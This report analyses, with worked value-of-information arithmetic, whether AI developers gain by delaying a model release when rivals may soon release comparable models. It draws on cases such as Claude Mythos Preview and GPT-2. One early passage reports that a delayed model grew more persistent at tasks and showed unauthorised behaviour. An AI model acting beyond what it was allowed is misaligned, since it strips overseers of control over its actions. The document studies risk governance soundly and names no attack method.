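# Competitor Releases and the Value of Delaying an AI Release

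## The choice between releasing now and waiting

An AI developer that has finished training a model can release it immediately or wait. It can release the model as a hosted service, which it can later alter or switch off, or publish the model's parameters as open weights, which anyone can download, run and modify, and which nobody can recall. The same ability can make a model both useful and dangerous. For example, a model that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair the software and the people who break into it. Waiting gives the developer time to learn how dangerous the model is and to reduce the danger, but it also delays the benefits to the public.

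The *value of waiting* is the expected gain from delaying a release instead of releasing now, minus the expected losses from the delay. Developers have argued that this value shrinks when a competitor may soon release a comparable model, since much of the harm may then occur even if they wait. Judging that argument requires first calculating the value of waiting in the simpler case of a developer with no competitor.

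### What a developer can do with the time

The most obvious use of a delay is testing. In September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised security concerns. According to NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026), the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the version "didn't quite meet the bar".

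A developer can also add safeguards. Earlier that month OpenAI had concluded that an upcoming model needed further safety measures before launch, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says Upcoming Model Is So Capable It Requires Stronger Guardrails* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes work of this kind. The company isolated the systems that run model-written code, cut risky workloads off from the internet and extended its automated monitoring. Most of this protects the company's own research systems, because a capable model can do damage before release, and holding it back removes only the risk from public use. OpenAI's later *Managing frontier AI risk* sorts safeguards by stage, with sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring once staff use a model, and protection against large-scale misuse at public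 release.

Outsiders can also use the delay if the developer warns them or gives them early access to the model. Anthropic gave about 50 partners access to its withheld model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could fix their software before attackers had a similar model. This is a *defender-first window*, a period when selected defenders can use a model before the public can. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in roughly a month. Serious bugs took an average of two weeks to patch.

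A company has options between releasing a model fully and withholding it. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), by August 2026 both companies were giving some models to selected partners first and slowing other releases, and OpenAI had paused some work, though neither had stopped altogether.

Extra time helps only to the extent that safety research turns it into protection, and nobody has measured how well it does so. The economist Li Gan centres a model of how fast a laboratory should develop AI on this point in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). In the model's numerical scenario, a laboratory that puts all its computing power into safety research needs 2.9 months to halve the monthly danger of catastrophe. If the research is half as productive as assumed, this takes 5.8 months.

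### What a delay costs, and to whom

The *social cost of delay* is what the world loses while a developer holds a model back. Bugs stay unfixed, research goes more slowly, and people spend another three months doing work by hand. The *private cost of delay* is what the developer loses in revenue and market position. The two can differ widely. If a customer makes do with an older product from another company, the developer loses the whole sale, but the world loses only the difference in quality between the two products.

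Estimates of what society loses by waiting depend heavily on the period counted. One policy that Gan examines begins with a period of pure safety research and then follows the original development path with a delay. When safety research is only just productive enough for the policy to work, customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, but all of it over the first two. The probability of catastrophe is then 8 percent, compared with 75 percent in the full-speed benchmark. These figures give only a sense of scale, because the inputs are judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan studies the pace of development rather than the timing of releases.

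OpenAI wrote of "great cost and delays" to its frontier research from the new security requirements, and put the overhead of monitoring at roughly 20 percent of the computing power monitored. The company itself bears these costs, although monitoring also uses chips that could have served customers.

Economic models of release distinguish the costs a laboratory bears from the costs to society. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) describes a private laboratory that maximises its profit minus χ times the harm, where χ is the share of the harm that the laboratory itself bears. A social planner counts all of the harm and the benefits to everyone. The laboratory in *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) is somewhere between these two. It chooses how long to reserve a model for defenders by weighing the defenders' gain against the opportunity cost of a later public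 release.

### Risk compared with what

The claim that a model "adds little risk" has no meaning without a *baseline*, the state of the world with which the model's risk is compared. For a model that helps with extortion, the baseline might be a world in which criminals have only search engines and existing hacking tools. *Marginal risk* is the risk the model adds to that baseline, and *absolute risk* is the total. If extortion costs victims 100 a year without the model and 130 with it, the marginal risk is 30 and the absolute risk is 130.

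Risk analysts usually start by estimating the risk without AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) first estimates each step of a harmful scenario without language models, using historical frequencies and expert review, and then estimates what the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does the same for scenarios such as phishing, data theft and ransomware. Other analysts compare a new model with the models people can already use, which gives a smaller estimate of the added risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against relying on that comparison alone, because the baseline rises with every release. If five releases in a row each raised the risk by 10 percent, the total would rise by 61 percent, though no single developer would have added much.

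The *counterfactual impact* of a developer's action is the difference between what happens if the developer takes it and what would happen otherwise. If a developer withholds a model, and burglars who would have used it break into the same houses with crowbars instead, withholding the model has no counterfactual impact on those burglaries.

The last concept is the *value of information*, which is how much a decision maker can expect a decision to improve because of something learned beforehand. A forecast of rain is valuable to a farmer only if it would lead the farmer to postpone the harvest. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research*, written for public health, states the general rule that information has value only if it changes the decision.

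### The calculation with no rival

Suppose a developer believes that its new model is dangerous with probability 0.2. Releasing the model brings the world a benefit of 30, in arbitrary units, but also does harm of 100 if the model is dangerous. A perfect test would show whether it is dangerous, but would take three months. The expected social loss from waiting is 6. This figure follows if, for example, the benefit of 30 builds up evenly over a year, after which a newer model takes over. A three-month delay then forfeits 7.5, but only in the 80 percent of cases where the model turns out to be safe and the developer releases it, so the expected loss is 0.8 × 7.5 = 6.

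Releasing now is worth 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10. With the test, the developer releases the model if it is safe and shelves it if it is dangerous. This is worth 0.8 × 30 = 24, which delay reduces to 18. The value of waiting is therefore 18 − 10 = 8.

The 8 is the value of the test's information, 14, minus the 6 lost to the delay. Without the test, the developer would release a dangerous model one time in five. Each such release leaves the world 70 worse off than shelving the model would have (a harm of 100, less the benefit of 30). The test prevents these releases, so its information is worth 0.2 × 70 = 14.

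Real tests miss some dangerous models. If the test catches only 70 percent of them and never raises a false alarm, the information is worth 0.7 × 14 = 9.8, and the value of waiting falls to 3.8.

| Choice | Worth if safe (probability 0.8) | Worth if dangerous (probability 0.2) | Expected worth before delay | Cost of delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 30 | −70 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wait for a perfect test | 30 | 0 | 24 | 6 | 18 |
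| Wait for a test that catches 70% | 30 | −21 | 19.8 | 6 | 13.8 |

In general, write p for the probability of danger, B for the benefit, H for the harm, s for the share of dangerous models that the test catches and c for the cost of delay. As long as releasing now beats shelving the model outright, and the test gives no false alarms,

value of waiting = s × p × (H − B) − c.

With the numbers above, a three-month test has to catch at least 43 percent of dangerous models to justify the delay. The probability p that the model is dangerous matters as much. At p = 0.05, even a perfect test is worth only 3.5, less than the 6 lost by waiting, so the developer should release at once. A perfect test breaks even when p is about 9 percent.

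False alarms also reduce the value of waiting. If the 70 percent test wrongly fails one safe model in ten, and the developer shelves every model that fails, the loss is 0.1 × 24 = 2.4 and the value of waiting drops from 3.8 to 1.4. Safeguards increase the value of waiting. If the developer has the perfect test and can repair half of the dangerous models well enough to release them safely within the same three months, that adds 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3, and the value of waiting rises from 8 to 11.

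A shorter test can be better than a longer one. If each month of delay causes a loss of 2, a one-month test that catches half of dangerous models gives information worth 7, for a net gain of 5. This is more than the net gain from the three-month test that catches 70 percent. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026), published in *Science*, recommends this sort of comparison, weighing what an evaluation reveals against its burden, which can include disruption to a model's deployment. Its criterion for a necessary evaluation is narrower and requires that no other evaluation be both at least as effective and less burdensome.

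These are all social values, and the developer's own can be quite different. Suppose it would earn 15 from releasing the model and would bear a tenth of any harm (χ = 0.1 in Commey's notation). It would still gain 15 − 10 = 5 by releasing a model it knew to be dangerous. No test result would change its choice, so the information is worth nothing to the developer and delay brings only a loss, although the same test is worth 14 to society. The test has private value only if the developer's share of the harm exceeds 15 percent.

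### Where the method comes from

Statisticians and economists developed this kind of calculation in the mid-twentieth century. *One if by Land, Two if by Sea* (2026) traces the formal study of the value of information back at least to David Blackwell's work on comparing experiments, and then through Dennis Lindley, Morris DeGroot and Ronald Howard. The version that business schools adopted owes most to Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer at Harvard. When the Business School asked Schlaifer to teach statistics, he decided that the standard works were wrong and began to build the subject around managers' decisions, as Raiffa (2002) recalls in *Decision Analysis*. Raiffa and Schlaifer's *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961, republished 2000) set out the mathematics.

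For students with less mathematics, Raiffa drew the problem as a tree with four moves. The decision maker chooses an experiment, sees its result, chooses a final act, and then learns the truth. For an AI release, the developer first chooses a test or decides not to test. It then sees the result, decides whether to release or shelve the model, and discovers, perhaps much later, whether the model was dangerous. One solves the tree from the end backwards, finding the best act after each possible result and then the best test.

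The probabilities in such a tree are often judgments, like the 0.2 above. Raiffa and Schlaifer collected many such judgments from engineers and marketing specialists and found them overconfident. Ranges that should have contained the true value half the time did so about a third of the time. An AI developer's estimate of its own model's danger deserves at least as much suspicion. Because the break-even point in the example is 9 percent, a similar error in p can reverse the decision.

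Raiffa's tree does not account for time. Health economists added it because patients go untreated while a health service waits for a better trial. Eckermann and Willan (2007), in *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA*, distinguish three options for a promising but uncertain treatment: adopt it, adopt it and run a trial, or delay it and run a trial. Their follow-up, *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008), shows that the value of delay equals the expected value of the evidence from the trial. When the decision is irreversible, delay with a trial is better than adoption without one if that value exceeds the cost of the information, including the expected loss to patients who go without the treatment. In the AI example, the corresponding comparison is 9.8 against 6. *A value of information framework*, which deals with toxicity tests for chemicals,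 includes a cost of delay for the same reason.

A developer can take the middle option, adopting and testing at once, by releasing a hosted model, watching it and withdrawing it if necessary. Suppose harm, like benefit, builds up evenly over a year, and the perfect test runs for three months while the public uses the model. A dangerous model then does harm of 25 and good of 7.5 before the developer withdraws it, so the strategy is worth 24 − 0.2 × 17.5 = 20.5, compared with 18 for waiting. If half of the harm comes in the first three months, the strategy is worth only 15.5, and waiting is better. Eckermann and Willan show that costs of reversal count against adopting first. Reversal is impossible for open weights, so a developer that releases them early cannot withdraw the model if the test later shows it is dangerous.

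The calculations so far set the harm at zero when the test finds danger and the developer shelves the model, which assumes that nobody else could release the same capability in the meantime. A health service that delays a treatment can usually assume something similar about its own patients, but an AI developer often cannot. In May 2026, when Anthropic explained why it was still withholding Mythos-class models from the public, it said it expected many other companies to develop equally capable models soon.

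## How the chance of a rival release changes the value of waiting

When a developer delays a release, a rival may end the wait early by offering the same capability. The rival's release can also make the developer's testing less useful, because shelving a dangerous model prevents less harm if people can get a similar one elsewhere.

The simplest way to calculate these effects is to assume that the rival's chance of releasing does not depend on what the developer does. Real companies do respond to each other. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), for example, models two firms that each watch whether the other has stopped developing before deciding whether to stop. The inputs here are illustrative and describe no actual company.

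### How far a delay postpones the capability

A *substitute* is another model that gives a particular user the same relevant capability. The *arrival rate*, written λ, is the chance per unit of time that a substitute becomes available, given that none has yet. If λ is constant, the average time until a substitute arrives is 1/λ, so a rival that takes five months on average has λ = 0.2 per month. The chance that it has not released after t months is e^(−λt), which is 82 percent after one month and 30 percent after six.

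Suppose the developer delays for d months. The world gets the capability when the rival releases or when the delay ends, whichever comes first. Each moment of the delay therefore counts only in the cases where the rival has not yet released. Adding up those moments from the start of the delay to its end gives

average postponement = (1 − e^(−λd)) / λ.

The expected postponement is close to d, the full delay, when the rival is very slow. It approaches 1/λ, the rival's mean arrival time, when the delay is very long, so no delay can postpone the capability by more than that on average.

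| Rivals | Chance of a rival release within six months | Average postponement from a six-month delay | Most that any delay could achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, mean arrival 12 months | 39% | 4.7 months | 12 months |
| One, mean arrival 5 months | 70% | 3.5 months | 5 months |
| One, mean arrival 2 months | 95% | 1.9 months | 2 months |
| Three, each with mean arrival 12 months | 78% | 3.1 months | 4 months |

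Against the two-month rival, the first three months of delay postpone the capability by 1.6 months, and the next three add only a third of a month. A short delay therefore gives a developer with a close rival most of the postponement that a longer delay would.

The bottom row of the table follows from the rule, which Commey also uses, that the arrival rates of independent rivals add. Three rivals with rates of 1/12 per month would each take twelve months on average, but their combined rate is 1/4, so the first arrives after four months on average. That is sooner than the single rival at five months. The rule also covers the other routes to the capability that Commey lists, including theft, leaks, distillation (training a model on another model's outputs) and access bought through intermediaries, so a developer that counts only competitors' official launches will set λ too low.

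But rivals often don't release independently. Several companies may be waiting for the same new chips, or all learn the same technique from one published paper. If the three rivals always released together, they would count as one, and a six-month delay would postpone the capability by 4.7 months instead of 3.1. If a shared cause accounted for half of each rival's arrival rate, the delay would postpone it by 3.8 months. Commey's model leaves out shared causes, as does any estimate that just adds up the competitors.

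The constant rate is also an assumption. A company that has just begun to test its model is much more likely to release it in four months than tomorrow. Medical statisticians face the same problem with patients' survival and have a measure that works however the risk changes over time. *Restricted mean survival time*, a paper on the design of clinical trials, defines the measure as the average survival time up to a chosen horizon, which equals the area under the survival curve to that horizon. For an AI release, "survival" means that no rival has released yet, and the horizon is the length of the delay.

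The way a rival's chance of release changes over time can matter a good deal, even when its mean arrival time stays the same. If a rival cannot release for three months and then takes another two on average, its mean arrival time is five months, as in the second row of the table. But a six-month delay postpones the capability by 4.6 months on average instead of 3.5, and a three-month delay postpones it by the full three months.

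Uncertainty about the rate itself, by contrast, lowers the expected postponement. Suppose a developer thinks its rival's mean arrival time is equally likely to be two months or twelve. Averaging the table's postponements for those two cases gives 3.3 months. Averaging the arrival times first, to seven months, and then applying the formula gives 4.0 months, which is too high. The rate can also change between generations of models. SemiAnalysis' *are open models catching up* reports that open models take half as long to catch up with each new generation, and halving a twelve-month arrival time would cut the postponement from 4.7 months to 3.8.

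A developer also has to decide which capability a substitute must match. Commey points out that a model may be an adequate substitute for finding software flaws but not for carrying out a break-in unaided, so the same delay can last its full length for one use and end early for another. The effect can also differ between attackers and defenders. Commey's illustrative baseline assumes that substitutes arrive at a rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for ordinary defenders, because attackers have more ways to get them. At those rates, a six-month delay holds attackers back by 4.8 months on average and defenders by 5.1.

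A rival can also cut short a defender-first window. The model by Landolt and colleagues leaves this out, because it has only one laboratory.

### What a test is worth when a rival may release first

Delaying a release postpones software repairs as well as attacks, so whether waiting is worthwhile depends on what the developer learns in the meantime, not on the length of the delay alone. In the running example (a 0.2 chance of danger, a benefit of 30 and a possible harm of 100), a perfect three-month test gains 14 and the delay loses 6, so the value of waiting is 8.

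Let q be the chance that a rival releases a substitute during those three months. With a constant arrival rate, q is 22 percent if the rival's mean arrival time is twelve months, 45 percent if it is five months and 78 percent if it is two. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that any rival release during the wait happens on the first day.

The rival's model may not replace the developer's completely. The *marginal share* of harm, h, is the fraction of its harm that the developer's model still adds when released after the rival's. The marginal share of benefit, b, is defined the same way. If h is 0.5, a dangerous model that would have added harm of 100 adds only 50 when released after the rival's.

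No rival appears with probability 1 − q, and in that case the earlier calculation still holds. Shelving a dangerous model prevents a loss of 70 to the world, and the delay causes a loss of 6.

With probability q the rival has released. Shelving a dangerous model now avoids harm of 100h and gives up a benefit of 30b, so it saves 100h − 30b. If that is negative, the developer will release the model whatever the test finds, and the information is worth nothing. Delaying a safe model costs 6b, because the public already has the rest of the benefit from the rival. Putting the two cases together,

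value of waiting = 0.2 × [(1 − q) × 70 + q × max(0, 100h − 30b)] − 6 × [(1 − q) + q × b].

| Chance of rival release (q) | Share of harm still added (h) | Share of benefit still added (b) | Value of the test's information | Cost of delay | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 8.4 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
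| 0.8 | 0 | 1 | 2.8 | 6 | −3.2 |

When h and b are both zero, the rival's model is a perfect replacement, and an 80 percent chance of its release cuts the value of waiting from 8 to 1.6. If the developer's release would still add half of the harm and half of the benefit, the same chance cuts the value only to 4.8, which is more than half of the original.

### Why harm and benefit must both be discounted

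The bottom row of the table shows an easy mistake to make. A developer reasons that its rival will probably cause the harm anyway, so it counts only a fifth of the harm that waiting would prevent, but it still counts the full benefit that the public loses during the delay. The value of waiting then falls to −3.2, and the developer concludes that it should release now. Calculated this way, the value of waiting is negative whenever q is above 0.57, which happens when the rival's mean arrival time is about three and a half months or less.

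But a rival's release would also bring benefits. If criminals can use the rival's model to find flaws in a hospital's software, the hospital's staff can use it to find and repair them. The chance of a rival release therefore reduces both the harm that waiting prevents and the benefit that it withholds. Discounting both the harm and the benefit gives 1.6, and waiting is still the better choice.

This result is more general than the example. When the two shares are equal, so that h = b = m, the formula reduces to

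value of waiting = 8 × [1 − q × (1 − m)].

The part in brackets is never negative, so the rival can shrink the value of waiting but cannot turn a gain into a loss. The break-even points also stay the same as in the case without a rival, at about 9 percent for the chance of danger and 43 percent for the test's catch rate. A rival with equal shares therefore makes the decision matter less but gives no reason to change it.

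80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) considers the same reasoning in career choice, where the argument is that a job has little counterfactual impact if somebody else would have taken it. People use this argument both to excuse harmful jobs and to dismiss useful ones. 80,000 Hours objects to both uses because knowing that somebody else might take the job shows only that its impact is smaller than it looks, not how much smaller. If a job does a great deal of harm, halving its estimated impact still leaves a lot of harm.

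Guidance on AI risk often describes only how a rival release reduces the harm a model adds. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) advises that an open model adds minimal risk if it merely replicates capabilities that are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. That is reasonable, but such a model also adds little benefit. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the idea of marginal risk to open releases, but a developer weighing a delay also needs to consider marginal benefit. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), sets risk thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. The same passage mentions the "enormous benefits" of models that pose no catastrophic risk, without addressing whether those benefits are unique.

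In its 2024 report on models with widely available weights, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) defined marginal risks and marginal benefits against the same baseline of closed models and other technologies, and excluded from both any effect that a closed model would have equally. NTIA added that the existence of other, equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe one. The formula gives some support to this warning. If a perfect substitute is certain to appear at once, q is 1 and the value of waiting is zero, so the developer does no good by either waiting or hurrying.

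Another problem with the −3.2 is that it holds only if the developer waits the full three months whatever happens, and a developer can watch its rival and change its mind. If it believed that its model would add no harm after the rival's release and would still bring the full benefit, it could start to wait and then release on the same day as the rival. In the example it would lose nothing by doing so, and the value of waiting would be 1.6 even with the one-sided discount. If the rival released halfway through the wait, the public would lose six weeks of benefit, which is still less than three months. The likelihood of a rival's release is therefore a weaker reason not to start waiting than an actual release is to stop waiting.

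### When the developer's own losses decide

The social value of waiting falls as a rival release becomes more likely, while the developer's private loss from waiting usually rises. Suppose a developer cares about the public's gains and losses as much as its own, but also loses 5 in sales and standing if a rival with a perfect substitute releases first. It then values waiting at 8 × (1 − q) − 5q. At q = 0.5 this is 1.5, so it waits. At q = 0.8 it is −2.4, so it releases, although waiting would still be worth 1.6 to the public. The developer switches from waiting to releasing at about q = 0.62. If it gives the public's gain only half the weight of its own, that threshold falls to about 0.44.

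Such a developer may say that its rival has made waiting pointless. Releasing makes financial sense for the developer, but most of what it would lose by waiting is business that would go to the rival, which is not a loss to society. The rival has reduced the public benefit of waiting enough that the developer's private loss outweighs it.

Real private losses may be large. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month. Revenue grew 45 percent from the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz considers this a slowdown and links it partly to a period when the company's models had slipped relative to its rivals'. Delaying one model would cost only a fraction of that revenue, since customers would keep using the older ones. But a company growing this fast could still lose a good deal if its models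 trailed a rival's for a quarter.

Anthropic has warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures may slow its progress compared with competitors and affect its revenue, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). The prospectus also describes a delay of over a month to the training of a new model while the company strengthened its protection against theft. The delay shows that a company will sometimes accept this risk, though protecting a model from thieves serves its commercial interests as well as the public's.

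An economic model in Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, suggests how strongly competition could weigh against delay. In the model, three laboratories choose how fast to develop AI. Each keeps the whole gain from its own speed but counts only its share of the danger that its speed adds. In the baseline scenario, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard of catastrophe (the sum of the monthly hazards) by 0.083, but the laboratories still do not slow down. Impatience and the uncounted danger together would explain passing up a reduction of only 0.0075. Competition for commercial leadership must account for the rest, about nine tenths of the total.

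The nine tenths comes from Gan's assumption that racing laboratories put half of their computing power into research, not from a measurement of anybody's motives. Gan chose the strength of the contest that would produce this share. Like Gan's other paper, this one concerns the pace of development, not the timing of releases. Its main use here is to show how a private calculation can differ from a joint one even when everybody agrees about the danger.

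Business studies of timing usually count only the firm's own costs and benefits. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), which models how companies decide when to adopt AI, treats competition as an opportunity cost and subtracts it from the value of waiting. This is correct for a firm working out what is best for itself. But if an AI developer used the same subtraction to argue that delay was useless to the public, it would be presenting a private cost as a social one.

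Even for the firm, a higher chance of a competitor arriving does not always mean it should hurry. *Timing Options for a Startup with Early Termination and Competition Risks* (2016) calculates when a start-up should enter a market, and when it should give up, if a competitor may arrive at a given rate. The start-up enters earlier when it expects the competitor to reduce its profits only a little after entry. A faster arrival rate makes it abandon the project sooner in some scenarios and later in another. A developer that expects a rival to take most of its customers within weeks has less to gain from being first than one that expects to keep them.

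### Where the result fails

The conclusion that a rival reduces the value of waiting without making it negative assumes that the shares of harm and benefit are equal. In the running example, the shares can differ somewhat, since waiting is still worthwhile after the rival has released as long as h is more than 60 percent of b. Below that, the developer should release without finishing the test.

Commey describes a case in which h could be very low. If a hostile state already has an adequate substitute, withholding the model does not weaken the state, but it may leave defenders without a useful tool. For that adversary, it is correct to discount the harm of release but not the benefit. But the calculation must also include attackers with fewer resources. Commey expects opportunistic attackers to have hardly any substitutes, so a public release gives them nearly the full increase in capability,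 which raises h.

The shares can also be unequal in the opposite direction. In another of Commey's examples, defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers, and a release adds 3.7 times as much capability to attackers as to defenders over a year. If h were 0.8 and b were 0.4 in the running example, an 80 percent chance of a rival release would raise the value of waiting from 8 to 10.6, because the rival would already have provided most of the benefit while most of the harm would still depend on the developer.

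Timing alone can have the same effect as unequal shares. The formula treats any rival release during the wait as if it happened on the first day, and it ignores later releases. Suppose that a rival with a perfect substitute can arrive at any point in the year, at a constant rate, and that harm and benefit both build up evenly over the year. In that case, shelving a dangerous model prevents harm only until the rival arrives. A fast rival therefore removes most of the gain from shelving, which builds up over twelve months, but less of the benefit lost by delaying, which falls entirely in the first three months.

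The value of waiting is 3.5 if the mean arrival time of the rival's release is twelve months, 0.8 if it is five months, and −0.8 if it is two months. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the mean falls below about 3.6 months, even though the calculation discounts harm and benefit by the same rule. The result depends heavily on when the harm occurs. If half the harm comes in the first three months, perhaps because attackers move before anyone has repaired the software, the value of waiting with a two-month mean rises from −0.8 to 1.6. A developer that says its rival is too close for a delay to help should also say how quickly it expects harm to follow a release.

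Another exception arises if the developer's model is safer than the rival's and would draw users away from it. Suppose the rival has an 80 percent chance of releasing a perfect substitute on the first day, so that the value of waiting is 1.6. Suppose also that the rival's model does harm, and that a safe alternative would prevent 20 of this harm a year. If the rival has released and the developer's model is safe, a three-month delay gives up 5 of that benefit. The expected loss is 0.8 × 0.8 × 5 = 3.2, which lowers the value of waiting to −1.6. The value of waiting would be zero if a safe alternative prevented 10 of the harm a year.

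Drawing users away from a less safe rival model is a legitimate reason to release early, but it needs more evidence than a claim that a rival is coming. The developer has to show that its own model is safer, which the test is partly meant to establish, and that people would switch. A criminal who prefers the rival's model for its weak safeguards will not switch to a better protected one.

When a test is weak, waiting has little or no value for a rival release to reduce. If the test catches only 30 percent of dangerous models, the value of waiting is −1.8 with no rival. An 80 percent chance of a perfect substitute changes this to about −0.4, so waiting is still a mistake, but a smaller one. With a test that catches 70 percent, the value is 3.8 without the rival and 0.8 with it. If running the test also takes staff and computing power worth 1, whether or not a rival appears, the net value falls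 from 2.8 without the rival to −0.2 with it. A close rival can therefore make a modest test no longer worth running.

The quality of the available tests is hard to establish. NTIA noted that most research on the capabilities of such models uses models that developers have already released, and that this evidence cannot measure the risks of a future model in advance. This gives a developer a reason to wait when a rival releases first, because the rival's model then provides evidence about the developer's own. Suppose the 70 percent test would catch every dangerous model if the developer could also study three months of public use of a similar one, and that h and b are both 0.5. With an 80 percent chance of a rival release, the value of waiting is 4.0, slightly more than the 3.8 it would be with no rival. Perfect detection is a generous assumption, and the public bears the harm that provides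 the evidence. But a developer that releases on the same day as its rival learns nothing from the rival's experience before deciding.

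## How soon rivals catch up with a model that is held back

The calculations so far treated the rival's arrival time as known, but a developer has to estimate it from very few cases, because few developers have held back a finished model for long. Two of the best-documented cases are OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. In both, another group published an arguably equivalent model about five or six months later.

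### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which wrote unusually fluent text for its time. The company held back the full model because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released a version with 124 million parameters immediately, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. This staged release, as OpenAI called it, let researchers study each version before the company decided about the next.

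OpenAI wrote in August that it had spoken to more than five groups that had already replicated GPT-2. Two days after that month's release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy. OpenAI had not released its training data, so they rebuilt it from the company's description. They estimated the cost at about $50,000 of cloud computing. Their copy predicted text about as well as the original on most of the datasets they tried.

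The copy appeared a little over six months after OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI published the full model two and a half months later, and in the meantime it was withholding very little from anyone willing to use the copy. In November the company said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Propagandists may have had little use for such a model, or they may not have started using one yet.

GPT-2 was cheap to copy, and OpenAI had published most of the recipe. A leading model in 2026 costs far more to train, so two students cannot reproduce it. But several companies now train such models and may reach the same capability without copying anyone.

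### Claude Mythos Preview in 2026

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because it was unusually good at writing exploits, code that uses a software flaw to break into a system. Earlier models could find flaws but rarely exploit them. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts when Anthropic tested it on flaws it had found in the Firefox browser.

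| Date in 2026 | Months after the restriction | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 0 | Anthropic gives Mythos Preview to about 50 partners only |
| Later in April | Under 1 | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 broadly |
| 2 June | 1.8 | Anthropic adds about 150 partners and forecasts when others will catch up |
| First half of June | About 2 | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public with safeguards |
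| 16 June | 2.3 | The Chinese company Z.ai publishes the weights of GLM-5.2 |
| 16 July | 3.3 | The Chinese company Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 |
| 14 August | 4.2 | Z.ai announces GLM-5.3 |
| Late August | 4.7 | Z.ai publishes GLM-5.3's weights |
| 29 September | 5.7 | Anthropic states that models similar to Mythos Preview have arrived |

In June 2026, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* predicted that many other companies would have "Mythos-class" models within 6 to 12 months, that is, between December 2026 and June 2027. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights less than three months later. The forecast could still prove right, because it was about many companies. But a capability can be held back only until the first adequate substitute is released, so a developer that plans around the date when many companies will have caught up will overestimate how long it has.

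Anthropic's own wait was short. On 2 June it wrote that no developer, as far as it knew, had safeguards strong enough for a general release of such a model, and by mid-June it had released Fable 5. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, the US government then limited use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (the successor to Mythos Preview) to citizens, and Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5, a day before Z.ai released GLM-5.2.

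Z.ai also delayed a release. After announcing GLM-5.3, it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safety controls, and gave selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that Z.ai's restriction was temporary, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of exploits.

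### Why "comparable" is disputed

GPT-5.5 was the first possible substitute for Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that it was the second model, after Mythos Preview, to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports the institute's view that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. If GPT-5.5 was an adequate substitute, a rival had caught up with the model Anthropic was holding back within a month.

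Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gives two reasons why Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 looked so similar. Some evaluators had tested an early version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, and not the stronger version that partners received in April. Both models also scored close to the maximum on many of the first tests, so those tests could not show a large difference in ability.

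Epoch AI, a research group, combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead (1 to 5 months). The best estimates are four months apart, but the intervals overlap, so the true gap between the two models could be much smaller or larger.

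The gap also depends on the test. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in exploiting 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. In May, Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had achieved full control on 21 of the flaws, while only one other model had achieved it on any, with 2. The lead was much narrower on ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 flaws, where Mythos Preview produced 157 working exploits and GPT-5.5 produced 120. GPT-5.5 may have come closer there because the task was easier, since the ExploitGym scores that Epoch AI used came from tests with standard security protections off, while the ExploitBench tests kept them on.

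OpenAI also had a specialised version, GPT-5.5-Cyber, which by 23 June outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). But only registered organisations can use GPT-5.5-Cyber, so it is a substitute for defenders but hardly for criminals.

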